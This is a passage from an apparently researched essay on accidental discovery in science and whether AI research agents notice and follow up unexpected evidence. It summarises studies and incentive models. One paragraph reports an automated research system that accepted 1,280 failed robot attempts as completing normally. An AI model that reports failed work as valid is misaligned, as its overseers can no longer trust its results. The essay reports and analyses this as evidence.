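The estimate goes back to Dunbar and his colleague Jonathan Fugelsang, who used data from the laboratory meetings. They found that just over half of experimental results were unexpected, but a result is much less than a discovery. An account of Dunbar's work quoted by the Foresight Institute also refers to results rather than discoveries, and adds that in some laboratories more than three-quarters of the data was unexpected.

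Only about 12% of all the results were surprises that the scientists saw again and then explained with theory, so most of the surprises did not lead to an explanation of a repeated result. Even the 12% is not a rate of discovery, because a new explanation can be wrong or unimportant. Estimating how many discoveries are accidental would require tracing a sample of discoveries back to their origins, which Dunbar's team did not set out to do. The 30% to 50% figure is a reasonable description of how often experiments surprise good molecular biologists, but it should not be used as an estimate of how much of science is accidental.

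### Accidents that someone else would have had

Even a perfect count of accidental discoveries would exaggerate how much science depends on particular accidents, because another researcher might soon have found the same thing. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did the theory of natural selection. Robert Merton, who described the serendipity pattern, also studied such multiple discoveries and believed they were the norm in science. If he was right, missing an accident would usually only delay a discovery, and the harm would depend on the length of the delay.

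*Predictable serendipity* applies this argument to accidental discoveries. The study finds that discoveries usually credited to luck tend to follow soon after someone builds a powerful new tool, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them. For example, discovering X-rays required a discharge tube, and researchers found the hepatitis B virus using gel diffusion, which makes proteins react visibly in a gel. On this view, such discoveries depend more on the tool than on the person using it.

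The discovery of the cosmic background radiation fits this well, because Bell's engineers could dismiss the excess noise until Arno Penzias built his cold reference source. Some accidental discoveries also happened more than once. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco both came across the effect of daylight on bacteria, and several groups rediscovered step-by-step reasoning in language models.

Penicillin fits much less well, since noticing a mould on a plate of bacteria required no new equipment. Neither did finding the antimicrobial substance in frog skin, which many scientists missed before Michael Zasloff noticed it. Researchers can have everything they need for a discovery and still miss it for years, so showing that others could have made it does not show that they soon would have.

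It is also hard to tell from the record how common multiple discovery is. Most people who were heading towards a result stop once it is published, so many potential second discoverers leave no trace, and this makes accidents look more essential than they were. But lists of discoveries also leave out any that depended on an accident that never happened. A discovery that many people were in a position to make is more likely to have been made by now and to be on the list, which makes accidents look less essential than they were.

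The biologist Telmo Pievani, by contrast, argues in *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* that innovators with prepared minds are better placed to catch irregular and disruptive findings, so the discoveries with the greatest impact are more likely to be serendipitous. The counts give this only limited support. Serendipity was reported in only one in six major discoveries. That is twice Campanario's rate for highly cited papers, but the methods are too different for a proper comparison.

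Automated research should have the least trouble reproducing the accidents that come with new tools. A laboratory run by software would be as exposed to them as a human one if it had the same instruments, and might have them sooner if it ran more experiments, though it would still have to notice them. Accidents that depend on one person's odd combination of interests, as the discovery of penicillin may have, would be harder to replace.

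### A plausible range

The main counts are far apart even without the 30% to 50% estimate.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues** | Drugs with a reported accident or unplanned use in their own history | 5.8% |
| **Campanario** | Highly cited papers whose authors credited serendipity | 8.3% |
| **Aslan and colleagues** | Papers with no topic in common with their grant, after merging | 11% |
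| ***Predictable serendipity*** | Major discoveries with a reported serendipitous moment | About 17% |
| **Herbert and colleagues** | Rate of serendipity in a survey of researchers | 17% |
| **Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues** | Drugs with an accident in their history, plus chemical relatives | 24.1% |
| **Aslan and colleagues** | Average share of a paper's topics missing from its grant, after merging | 33% |

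A plausible estimate is that about 5% to 30% of progress depends on unplanned findings, meaning that the advance would otherwise have come much later or not at all. The low end takes the lowest counts roughly at face value, assuming that unreported accidents about balance the reported ones that someone else would soon have had. The high end includes everything that people later built on an accident, as in the count of drugs and their relatives. If a calculation needs one number, one in six is the least bad choice because it comes from the broadest sample of important discoveries.

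This range is a judgement, not a statistical estimate, and the true figure could lie outside it. The two rates of 17% match by coincidence, since one comes from a survey and the other from historical reports. None of these studies weights discoveries by value, so a share of discoveries can't be read as a share of progress, and one discovery like penicillin can be worth more than a thousand ordinary papers. Most of the detailed counts come from medicine, where a single molecule can have many effects in the body and doctors are likely to hear about the unexpected ones. Nobody has made a comparable count for AI research.

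## Theory: when following up a surprise pays, and for whom

Even if one major advance in six depends on an unplanned finding, a laboratory should not investigate every odd result, because most are worthless. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often a surprise turns out to matter, how much time and money a follow-up takes, and how much of the benefit goes to whoever funds it.

### Two claims in one story

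In the thought experiment about the discarded antibiotic, the software discards the result and, because the design scored a yield of 0%, also learns to avoid similar designs. This makes it less likely to produce the antibiotic again, whereas a search that picked designs at random would keep making it.

According to the essay this story comes from, both the fixed target and the limits of the laboratory's instruments were to blame. These two problems need different solutions.

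The fixed target is the easier problem, because a laboratory can choose its next experiment by one number and still record many others. Suppose a second program predicts how much living matter each culture should contain. If most poor designs leave the bacteria alive, a dead culture will differ greatly from the prediction. The program could then check the neighbouring cultures, which would probably have died too if the incubator had failed, and put the same DNA into fresh bacteria. If those died as well, it could add some of the liquid to ordinary bacteria to see whether it killed them. This might take five or six experiments. Some researchers go further and reward an agent for surprise itself, such as Bayesian surprise, which measures how far evidence changes a prior belief.

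None of this happens unless somebody gives the second program a budget.

Instruments are a harder problem. The essay imagines a laboratory whose by-product would make a superb marker for a special camera, but the laboratory doesn't own one. No analysis of the data can recover an effect that no sensor picked up. Springer Nature Communities' *What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised* similarly argues that some surprises are a sign that the space a system is searching lacks a dimension, and that a larger system only searches the same space in finer detail.

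The limit could matter a lot because new instruments have driven much of science. The essay cites the physicist Freeman Dyson, who counted about twenty scientific revolutions in five hundred years that came from new tools and seven that came from new concepts.

Still, human laboratories face the same limit on any given day, as Bell's engineers did before Arno Penzias built his cold reference source. But people can build or borrow an instrument once they suspect something. An agent with a purchasing budget and a helpful technician could do some of this too, although the essay doubts that a complete AI scientist is possible until robots can make their own tools.

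Many effects also show up on some crude instrument. For example, a culture that has stopped growing stays clear instead of turning cloudy, which a cheap light sensor can detect. The limit is most serious for effects, like the imaginary marker, that show up on only one kind of instrument.

### What a follow-up costs

A simple calculation, using invented numbers that are easy to replace, shows when following up anomalies is worthwhile. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 experiments and 500 give anomalous results. Two of the 500 would lead to a valuable discovery, and for simplicity the other 498 are artefacts. Following up an anomaly takes the same resources as five ordinary experiments. For the two valuable anomalies, a follow-up succeeds 80% of the time.

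Following up every surprise takes 500 × 5 = 2,500 experiments and produces 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 discoveries on average. The laboratory breaks even if a discovery is worth 2,500 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1,563 experiments.

Now suppose the laboratory first screens the anomalies, perhaps by having a program read the logs. The screen keeps 90% of the real ones and removes 90% of the artefacts. On average, 1.8 real anomalies and 49.8 artefacts remain, and following them up takes 51.6 × 5 = 258 experiments. These produce 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44 discoveries, so the break-even value falls to about 179.

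| Policy | Total cost, in experiments | Discoveries | Break-even value of a discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow up everything** | 2,500 | 1.6 | 1,563 |
| **Screen first** | 258 | 1.44 | 179 |
| **Follow up everything, at 1 experiment each** | 500 | 1.6 | 313 |
| **Screen first, at 1 experiment each** | 52 | 1.44 | 36 |

The screen rejects a tenth of the real discoveries, but that loss is usually worth accepting. Checking the anomalies it rejects would take another 2,242 experiments and produce only 0.16 more discoveries, or about 14,000 experiments per extra discovery. With these numbers, a laboratory should ignore its anomalies if a discovery is worth less than 179 experiments, screen them if it is worth between 179 and 14,000, and check them all if it is worth more.

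Removing more artefacts lowers the break-even value further than keeping more real anomalies does, because artefacts are far more common. A screen that removed 99% of artefacts instead of 90% would lower the value from 179 to about 24, while one that kept 99% of real anomalies instead of 90% would lower it only to about 163. An AI system that was good at recognising broken equipment and coding errors would therefore make surprises worth following up at a much lower break-even value, even if it had no special ability to recognise which ones are important.

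The break-even value is proportional to the number of experiments a follow-up takes, so cutting that number from five to one cuts the value to a fifth. This favours research on software, where a follow-up may mean changing one line and running the program again. The laboratory should also be less selective when follow-ups take fewer experiments. If each takes only one, checking the rejected anomalies becomes worthwhile once a discovery is worth about 2,800 experiments.

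If automation makes ordinary experiments cheaper as well, the break-even value of a discovery stays the same when measured in experiments but falls in dollars. To break even, the screened laboratory needs each discovery to be worth about $17,900 if an experiment costs $100, but only $1,790 if it costs $10.

The calculation leaves out the effort of reading the logs, but if screening an anomaly takes a tenth as much effort as an experiment, the break-even value rises only from 179 to about 214. It also leaves out the benefit of finding an artefact, which can save later experiments from the same fault. This benefit may be one reason why the scientists Dunbar recorded followed up 69% of their surprises. Another may be that their first check was often just a repeat, which takes about as much effort as one experiment.

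The same arithmetic helps judge the Springer Nature essay's proposal to keep some laboratories "deliberately under-optimised", with experiments allowed to age and drift. Suppose this doubled the number of anomalies to 1,000 but raised the number that matter only from two to three. With the screen, each extra discovery would take about 353 experiments. That could be worthwhile, but the essay has no figures for how many real discoveries this approach would add or how many planned experiments it would spoil.

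Luck is a bigger problem for small projects than for large ones. A team with 500 experiments would have 25 anomalies and, even with the screen, only about a 7% chance of a discovery. The average return is as good as the large laboratory's, so a funder with hundreds of such teams could rely on it, but most team leaders would have to explain a detour that found nothing.

### When to try something new

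Economists and computer scientists call a wider version of this choice exploration versus exploitation. Exploration means trying options of unknown value, and exploitation means using the option that looks best so far. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) presents a simple model in which a worker chooses between a familiar method and a new one in each of two rounds. The familiar method succeeds with a known probability. The new method looks worse at first, but a success in the first round would make it look better than the familiar one.

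In Manso's example, a worker chooses between two methods in each of two rounds. The familiar method succeeds half the time, and the new one is expected to succeed 30% of the time. If the new method succeeds in the first round, that estimate rises to 70%, and the worker keeps using it. If it fails, the estimate drops to about 13%, and the worker goes back to the familiar method. Starting with the new method therefore gives 0.3 expected successes in the first round and 0.56 in the second (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5), for a total of 0.86. Using the familiar method twice gives 1.0, so exploring lowers the expected number of successes.

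Trying the new method is worthwhile if the worker has more time. It loses 0.2 successes in the first round and gains an average of 0.06 in every later one. If the worker decides after one try whether to keep using it, exploring produces more successes on average when there are at least five rounds.

Manso notes that working in a team has a similar effect, because everyone can adopt a better method once one person has found it. With his numbers, one member of a team of four should try the new method even over two rounds. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI research agent and pass a finding from one to all the rest. If 1,000 copies could use the new method, a trial that sacrifices 0.2 successes would gain 60 on average. Such a company therefore has a much stronger reason to explore than a single scientist does. It would need only a few copies to explore, provided it did not instruct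 them all to play safe.

### Searching without a target

Some computer scientists have tried ignoring the target altogether. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that a target can lead a search into a dead end. They studied simulated robots in mazes, each steered by a small neural network. A program breeds new networks from the ones that score best. The obvious score is how close a robot gets to the exit. But in a maze with a dead end beside the exit, robots that enter the dead end score well, and the program keeps breeding from them. Reaching the exit may require moving away from it first, which lowers the score.

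*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) quotes Lehman and Stanley as saying that such a target deceives the search by "actively pointing the wrong way". Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a robot only for behaving differently from earlier robots, for example by ending up somewhere new. Once many robots have ended up in the dead end, going there earns no reward, and the search spreads to the rest of the maze. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than rewarding progress, both in mazes and in teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

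The advantage can be large. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compared several methods on mazes of increasing difficulty. In the hardest maze, rewarding progress towards the exit and random search both failed in all 100 runs. Novelty search succeeded in 48 runs. Surprise search, a related method that rewards behaviour that differs from predictions based on the trend so far, succeeded in 67.

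*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* goes further, arguing that the more ambitious a target is, the less a score of progress towards it helps in finding a way to reach it. If research were scored on how close it came to curing a disease, nearly every useful early step would score close to zero. The discovery of step-by-step reasoning in language models fits this argument, since the players who made it were trying to do arithmetic inside a game and had no plan to improve AI in general.

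But novelty search has serious limits as a model of discovery. It failed in more than half of its runs on the hardest maze. The designers had built the mazes to mislead a search that followed the score, whereas in many real problems the score is a better guide. Someone also has to decide what counts as different behaviour. In a maze, that can be the robot's final position, which takes only two numbers to describe and has a limited range. A chemistry laboratory can produce endless new mixtures that are all useless, and its instruments determine which differences the software can detect.

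Reaching the exit is also a posed problem. A program can check whether a robot has reached it, so nobody needs to recognise the value of something unexpected. Of the five steps, novelty search increases exposure but does little for interpretation. It would have kept the antibiotic-making bacteria for being unusual, along with many other unusual failures, and the laboratory would still need a screen to pick them out.

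### Paying people to explore

In most research, a sponsor pays a worker, and the two may want different things. Manso adds this conflict to his model by letting the worker slack off. A worker who does so still succeeds a quarter of the time. The sponsor sees only whether each round succeeds or fails, and must base pay on that.

Ordinary performance pay works badly here because a bonus for early success encourages workers to use the familiar method, which succeeds half the time, instead of the new one, which succeeds only 30% of the time. The sponsor can't simply pay for effort either, because a worker trying the new method succeeds hardly more often in the first round than one who is slacking.

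Manso's solution is to pay nothing for an early success and to reward later ones. Two successes in a row are much more likely from someone exploring (21%) than from someone slacking (about 6%). They are slightly more likely from someone using the familiar method (25%), so if the new method demands enough effort from the worker, the best contract also pays something for early failure. Under that contract, a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, and in some cases so does a worker who fails twice.

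For the same reason, a series of short contracts cannot match a long one. Manso also finds that threatening to dismiss people who fail discourages slacking but makes the familiar method more attractive. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac et al., 2016) reaches a related conclusion with a different model. If a sponsor can observe neither a worker's ability nor their effort, the contract that earns the sponsor the most typically makes less able workers stop experimenting too soon.

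*Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), Manso's summary of this work, gives academic tenure as an example of protection against failure. It also describes a laboratory experiment in which people ran an imaginary lemonade stand for 20 periods and could either fine-tune the previous manager's choices or try something different, such as another location. Ederer and Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation* compared a fixed wage, a share of all profits, and a share of profits from the second half only. People paid only from second-half profits could fail early without losing pay, and they explored more and performed better than the others.

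An official policy of tolerating failure may not be enough to encourage risky experiments. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that used 25 branches to test new services. The bank expected 30% of the tests to fail, but only 10% did in the first year. The team's leader explained that too many failures would have made the rest of the bank reject them.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) provides the best evidence from real scientists. It compares two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for a specific project, typically for three to five years, and is hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, appoints scientists for about five years and lets them change direction. Its first review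 is lenient, and anyone it drops gets two more years of funding to wind down or find other support.

Azoulay and colleagues began with 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed as investigators between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. Removing those without a good match in the other group left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. The researchers gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators before appointment, and compared how much each group's output changed.

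By this estimate, a Howard Hughes appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%. The increase was 55% for papers among the 5% most cited and 97% for those among the top 1%. The appointed scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Their topics changed more than those of the prize winners, and a wider range of journals cited their work. The two groups had similar output for about three years after the appointments, and the gap opened after four or five.

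Manso's theory predicts this increase in both hits and flops. If the institute had just picked people who were about to do well, their number of flops would probably not have risen. But the study was not a randomised experiment, and the selection panels may have picked scientists who were already planning to branch out. The investigators also had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to less exceptional scientists, and that the institute's detailed feedback would be hard to provide on a larger scale.

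The study also measures risky research in general, which includes a lot of planned work. Its opening example is the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers told him to drop the third, a method for changing chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the money on it anyway. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work won him a share of a Nobel Prize, but he had set out to develop that method from the start.

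The immunologist Caetano Reis e Sousa gave The Scientist a closer example of serendipity, from a study of mice that lacked a certain protein. The mice resisted tumours. Then normal mice in the same cages became resistant too, which seemed to ruin the comparison. Mice eat each other's droppings, so his team suspected gut bacteria and confirmed it by transplanting them. The missing protein also carries vitamin D, and a diet rich in the vitamin made mice more resistant. The spread of resistance to the normal mice was the discovery, so a program that discarded contaminated controls would have missed it.

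Reis e Sousa credits flexible grants and a supportive institution with letting him pursue something far from his original question. In the same article, the sociologist Russell Funk suggests small grants that scientists could request when they see something unexpected. At the prices in the calculation above, such a grant could be very small, because it would need to cover only a few experiments at first.

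### Incentives for those who run agents

None of this research studied AI agents, so applying it to them requires some inference. Developers train many models by rewarding success on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. In that setting an odd result is usually a bug, and the best response is to fix it and carry on. An agent that stopped to investigate would use up its limited steps and gain nothing. After enough training, it might ignore surprises even for an operator who wanted to hear about them. Training on longer, more open-ended research tasks could weaken this habit, but someone would have to grade how the agent followed up surprises.

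In some ways, agents should be easier to motivate than people. They have no careers to protect, so an operator can tolerate an agent's failures without offering it a long contract. The operator can also read a log of everything the agent did. Manso finds that a sponsor who could observe the worker's actions perfectly would not need to base pay on results. But a log records only what an agent tried, and judging whether it was sensible to try is much harder. Rewarding agents for reporting anomalies could also produce many trivial reports, much as paying people for failure can encourage them to slack off. It would be safer to reward only anomalies that reappear when the experiment is repeated.

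Computing budgets need not rule out serendipity. In the calculation, following up every anomaly would add 25% to the cost of the research, while screening anomalies first would add under 3%. Deadlines may be a bigger obstacle. With Manso's numbers, a worker acting alone needs at least five rounds for exploration to be worthwhile, and the Howard Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead. An agent that has until tomorrow morning to improve a test score should exploit what it knows. The company running it may have much more time to explore, but only if someone there collects the leads that individual runs don't follow up.

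Another obstacle is that a discovery may be worth much more to the world than to the sponsor. Suppose it is worth 1,000 experiments in total, but the company that makes it can capture only 10% of that. The discovery is then worth 100 experiments to the company, less than the break-even value of 179, so the company doesn't check the anomaly even though society would gain more than five times the cost. Manso, citing the economist Richard Nelson, says of innovation in general that people explore too little when others can use what they learn.

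Follow-ups that need fewer experiments partly solve this. If each follow-up takes one experiment, the break-even value is 36, and the company would check its anomalies out of self-interest. A public funder could close the rest of the gap by paying for follow-ups, or by requiring laboratories to keep and share their odd results.

The problem should be smaller for AI companies doing research on AI. A finding about how to train models can improve every product they sell and every copy of the agents that do their research, so they keep much of the benefit. They have less reason to pursue a surprise that mostly helps others, such as an unexpected clue about a disease. They may also have less reason to investigate a newly discovered flaw in AI models if the public would bear most of the harm.

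### Who decides what is worth pursuing

So far the value of a discovery has been a number in a calculation. In practice someone has to estimate it, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can.

Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* raises four concerns about systems that predict discoveries or recommend research topics. One such system, SciMuse, generated 4,400 ideas for more than a hundred research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society, who rated nearly a quarter of the ideas 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest.

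Predictions about research can be self-fulfilling. If scientists work on whatever a system recommends, its forecasts will look accurate whether or not the topics were any good. The system might speed up discoveries that people would have made anyway, or lead them to good ideas they would have missed. It might also draw them into worthless projects, or away from valuable ones that only people would have thought of. Telling these effects apart would require knowing what scientists would have done without the system.

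Khosrowi also doubts that the systems predict the right thing. They learn from published papers, which reflect funding, fashion and personal connections as well as merit, so a topic they predict will be studied may not be worth studying. The data also leave out unpublished work, which matters especially for serendipity because most abandoned anomalies are never published.

His third concern is that such systems may be good at combining familiar ideas but poor at suggesting new ways to think about a problem. If everyone uses the same few systems, research could also become more uniform. His last concern is that deciding which questions matter is partly a moral and political choice, which on some views belongs to people by definition. Khosrowi points out that goals often change during research, as they did when Pfizer's heart drug turned out to have a more marketable side effect. This makes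 it harder to divide the work by having people set the goals and machines pursue them.

In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman reject the argument that AI cannot make discoveries because it lacks the mental capacities critics say a discoverer needs: competence in the field, awareness of the limits of that competence, and broad knowledge of the subject. They reply that these capacities are part of how humans make discoveries but are not essential to discovery itself. In their view, discovery depends on whether the work reveals or closes a gap in our knowledge.

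Duede and Friedman's main example is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who discovered pulsars in 1967 as a second-year doctoral student. She noticed that some "scruff" on the chart from a new radio telescope did not look like the rest of the sky. She couldn't explain it or tell whether it mattered, but she kept collecting data and took it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. They argue that a suitably programmed machine with no capacity for reflection might have done the same.

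The example partly supports them, because it shows that someone can notice an anomaly without a theory that explains it. But Bell Burnell knew what the chart normally looked like, and she cared enough to pursue the difference. Both are forms of competence, though they don't amount to mastery of astrophysics. She also needed others to help establish what she had found.

Their AI examples are less relevant to serendipity because both close gaps that people had already identified. One is a system that improved the rules for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. A language model proposed rules, a program counted the bins each one used, and the cycle ran about a million times. The other is an imagined future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Like the laboratory that discarded its antibiotic, the packing system was designed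 to evaluate results by a single score and nothing else. Duede and Friedman make a good case that AI can solve posed problems in ways that deserve to be called discoveries, but their only detailed example of revealing an unknown gap is a human one.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Duede and Friedman ask whether a machine can make a discovery at all. In the calculation, the answer affects how many real anomalies the machine recognises and how often its follow-ups succeed. Khosrowi mainly asks who should decide what a discovery is worth. A machine could become excellent at recognising real effects and still have no basis for deciding whether a chemical company should develop an antibiotic.

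That decision does not have to slow the research down much. In the screened laboratory, about 52 of the 10,000 experiments would reach the follow-up stage, and a machine could run those follow-ups without human approval. People would need to judge only the few results that held up, as long as the system could report findings nobody had asked for.

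## Experiments on whether AI agents notice and use unexpected evidence

An automated laboratory can follow up surprises only if its agents notice them and revise their conclusions when they should. Several groups tested this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, agents did not use evidence in most runs, while in another they drew almost perfect conclusions from it. The difference is largely due to how much of the problem the experimenters had set up for the agents.

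### Reading the logs of 25,000 runs

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, reported in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They gave AI research agents tasks in eight areas of science and collected more than 25,000 runs. In four areas, the agent mostly had to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, it had to work out something hidden. For example, one task was to identify the metal ions in a limited sample of an unknown solution by adding reagents, measuring acidity and watching for coloured solids. The eighth area, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell between these two types.

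The models were GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and GPT-OSS-120B. Much stronger models exist now. The agents handled guided procedures well, but when they had to identify ions or work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, even the best agent scored below 60% on the broadest version of the task.

The team also analysed a sample of 626 traces, the step-by-step logs of runs, to see how the agents reached their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each message as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement and so on, although it was one of the models under test. On a second pass, it linked the messages, for instance connecting a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicted. The team then searched the resulting graphs for patterns. It counted an agent as having ignored evidence if the trace contained a piece of evidence that no later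 step used.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignored some evidence** | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| **Never updated a belief** | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| **Revised a belief after a refutation** | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| **Left a hypothesis untested** | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| **Tested one hypothesis in several ways** | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

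The 68% figure is the share of traces with at least one unused piece of evidence, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored evidence in the most traces, but it was also the most likely to revise its hypothesis after a refutation. It tended to make more tool calls than the other two models, so it had more chances to leave a result unused. Under the labelling instructions, every tool reply also counted as evidence, even for a routine step such as copying a file. That may be why the rate was higher for known procedures (82%) than for tasks with something to discover (60%).

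The figures on belief revision are more worrying, though an agent whose first guess is right has no reason to revise it. The exact percentages are not very reliable. Three experts who checked 25 traces accepted about 96% of the labels, but they hardly agreed on which ones were wrong. The appendix also lists revision after refutation at 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, far below the figures in the table.

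In another part of the study, which doesn't depend on the labels, the team started some runs with steps copied from an earlier run. On the ion and spectra tasks, giving agents one or two steps from a successful run did not help; only giving them nearly the whole run did. When agents took over near the end of a failed run, they succeeded at most 12% of the time. They rarely abandoned the mistaken reasoning they had inherited, much like the students in Kevin Dunbar's gene experiment who stuck to the hypothesis he had given them. No human scientists attempted these tasks, so nobody knows how often a chemist would have recovered from the same position.

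### False results in a research project

An agent that uses all its evidence still has to recognise which results to doubt. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested whether agents can do this by planting false results. It turned 30 neuroscience papers into "research trees", which record the questions each paper addressed and which questions had to come before others. The agent sees the paper's broad topic, proposes a question and designs a study. Software finds the closest study in the paper and returns that study's result. The agent can then repeat the study, move on to another question or draw a conclusion.

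In some runs, Cui had the software sometimes return a plausible but false result instead, and he controlled how often this happened. He counted an agent as spotting a false result if it immediately asked to repeat the study. As false results became more common, the agents generally asked for more repeats, but they still missed many of them. Cui also showed the models the same false results on their own and asked whether each was scientifically valid. Many models were right only about half the time, and the share of false results they caught could be even lower in the middle of a project. He calls this "cognitive tunneling" and attributes it to the agents being too occupied with tracking a growing project and planning the next step to doubt the latest result.

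The evidence for tunnelling is weaker than it looks. Asking an agent whether a statement is valid invites doubt, whereas the agents in the project hardly ever asked to repeat a true result. An agent that caught 30% of the false results and never questioned a true one would be right 65% of the time on an even mix, compared with 50% by chance. The agents may therefore have become more reluctant to question results without becoming worse at telling true from false. The two settings also differ in more than length, because an agent in mid-project has other choices to make as well as more text to keep track of. Planting the same false result early in some projects and late in others would isolate the effect of length.

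Whatever the cause, the agents left many false results unchallenged, even though their instructions allowed them to repeat any study whose outcome seemed unreliable. But some of the planted results may have contained no clue that they were false, and Cui did not test whether neuroscientists could spot them.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) examines logs of 30 runs in which an agent built on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after the experimenters altered its inputs, though it had succeeded with the originals. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value or an answer might be wrong. The sample excludes runs in which the agent noticed the problem and recovered, so 27 out of 30 is not the rate at which it misses errors.

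*Agon* (2026), a paper on an automated research system, describes a failure much like that of the imaginary laboratory that threw away its antibiotic. In a robotics experiment, the robot never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, but every attempt was reported as completing normally, and the system accepted them all. In other robotics videos, grippers closed on empty air, and the system still treated the runs as valid. The paper attributes these failures to the system having no model of what a normal result should look like. These are anecdotes, and the paper does not count how often such failures happened. But the evidence was on video, so better recording would not have helped.

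### Finding a fact and thinking to look for it

Sometimes an agent goes wrong because it never looks for new evidence. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) collected deaths of public figures and departures from public office that happened after the tested models' training data ended. They asked about each event both directly and indirectly. For example, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. The direct question was whether he was alive. The indirect question asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword to an anthology on programming languages, and an agent failed if it recommended Hoare.

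An agent might also leave Hoare out by chance. To guard against this, Phukan and colleagues first asked each indirect question three times with web search off, and kept it only if the model recommended the person every time. If the agent then left the person out with search on, this suggested that it had learned of the death.

The experiment covered eight models at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. At high effort, nearly all set-ups scored at least 96.5% when the question asked directly about a death. With the AI companies' own search tools, accuracy was lower on the indirect questions than on the direct ones, by a median of 27.5 percentage points at high effort and 40.5 at low effort. The drop was smaller for people who had left office, at 15 points with high effort, perhaps because models treat a change of officeholder as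 likely.

Most of the failures on deaths occurred because the model did not run a search that could have revealed the death. This was true of at least three-quarters of these failures in 13 of the 15 set-ups whose searches the team could inspect. Even at high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 made no search for 23% of the questions involving deaths. When it searched at least twice, it did about as well as the other models. More reasoning helped mainly because it led models to search. GPT-5.4 improved from 35.5% to 94.5% when the team raised its effort from low to high.

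Finding a fact on request and looking for it unprompted are different skills, because an agent asked a direct question already knows what to check. An agent answering an indirect question has to identify the assumptions behind its answer, realise that one may no longer be true, and decide that it is worth checking. For example, an agent that lists possible authors is implicitly assuming they are alive. Telling an agent to verify everything would probably help, but the number of checks grows quickly because each replacement for a rejected candidate brings new assumptions.

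An agent also can't check an assumption it doesn't think of. Phukan and colleagues imagine someone asking where to go on safari after a drought has driven the animals away from a popular reserve. A careful agent might confirm that the reserve is open and recommend it without thinking to check for a drought. An agent that knows about the drought can easily infer that sightings will be poor, but listing everything that could spoil a safari is much harder.

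A web-search test like this applies only partly to science. Laboratories do fail by leaving an assumption unchecked, as Barry Marshall's did with its 48-hour rule. But Lewis Thomas could see his rabbits' ears droop, whereas the agent in *BlindToChange* has to go and find the unexpected fact. Of the five steps, the test therefore mostly measures exposure. It shows little about whether an agent would notice an anomaly in data it already had.

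The hidden fact also matters to the task, since someone who has died can't write a foreword. An anomaly that leads to a serendipitous discovery may have no effect on the task, as with the drooping ears, so an agent has even less reason to look for one. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models that omit otherwise reportable safety critical signals* (2026) concerns a closer parallel, in which models given a task leave out warning signs they could otherwise report.

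### When the problem is laid out

Models do far better when someone else has formulated the problem. Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior. When a result comes in, the rule multiplies each prior by how likely that result would be if the hypothesis were true, then scales the products so they add up to 100%.

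The laboratory with the dead bacteria is a simple example, again with invented numbers. Suppose a culture produces no yield, and there are three possible explanations: the design doesn't work, the incubator is faulty, or the bacteria are making an antibiotic. The bacteria would die 1% of the time under the first explanation and 90% of the time under either of the others. The laboratory finds that the culture is dead, then checks the neighbouring cultures and finds them healthy. The neighbours would be healthy only 2% of the time if the incubator were faulty, but always under the other two explanations.

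| Explanation | Prior | After finding the culture dead | After finding its neighbours healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The design does not work** | 90% | 9.1% | 77% |
| **The incubator is faulty** | 9.9% | 90% | 15.3% |
| **The bacteria make an antibiotic** | 0.1% | 0.9% | 7.7% |

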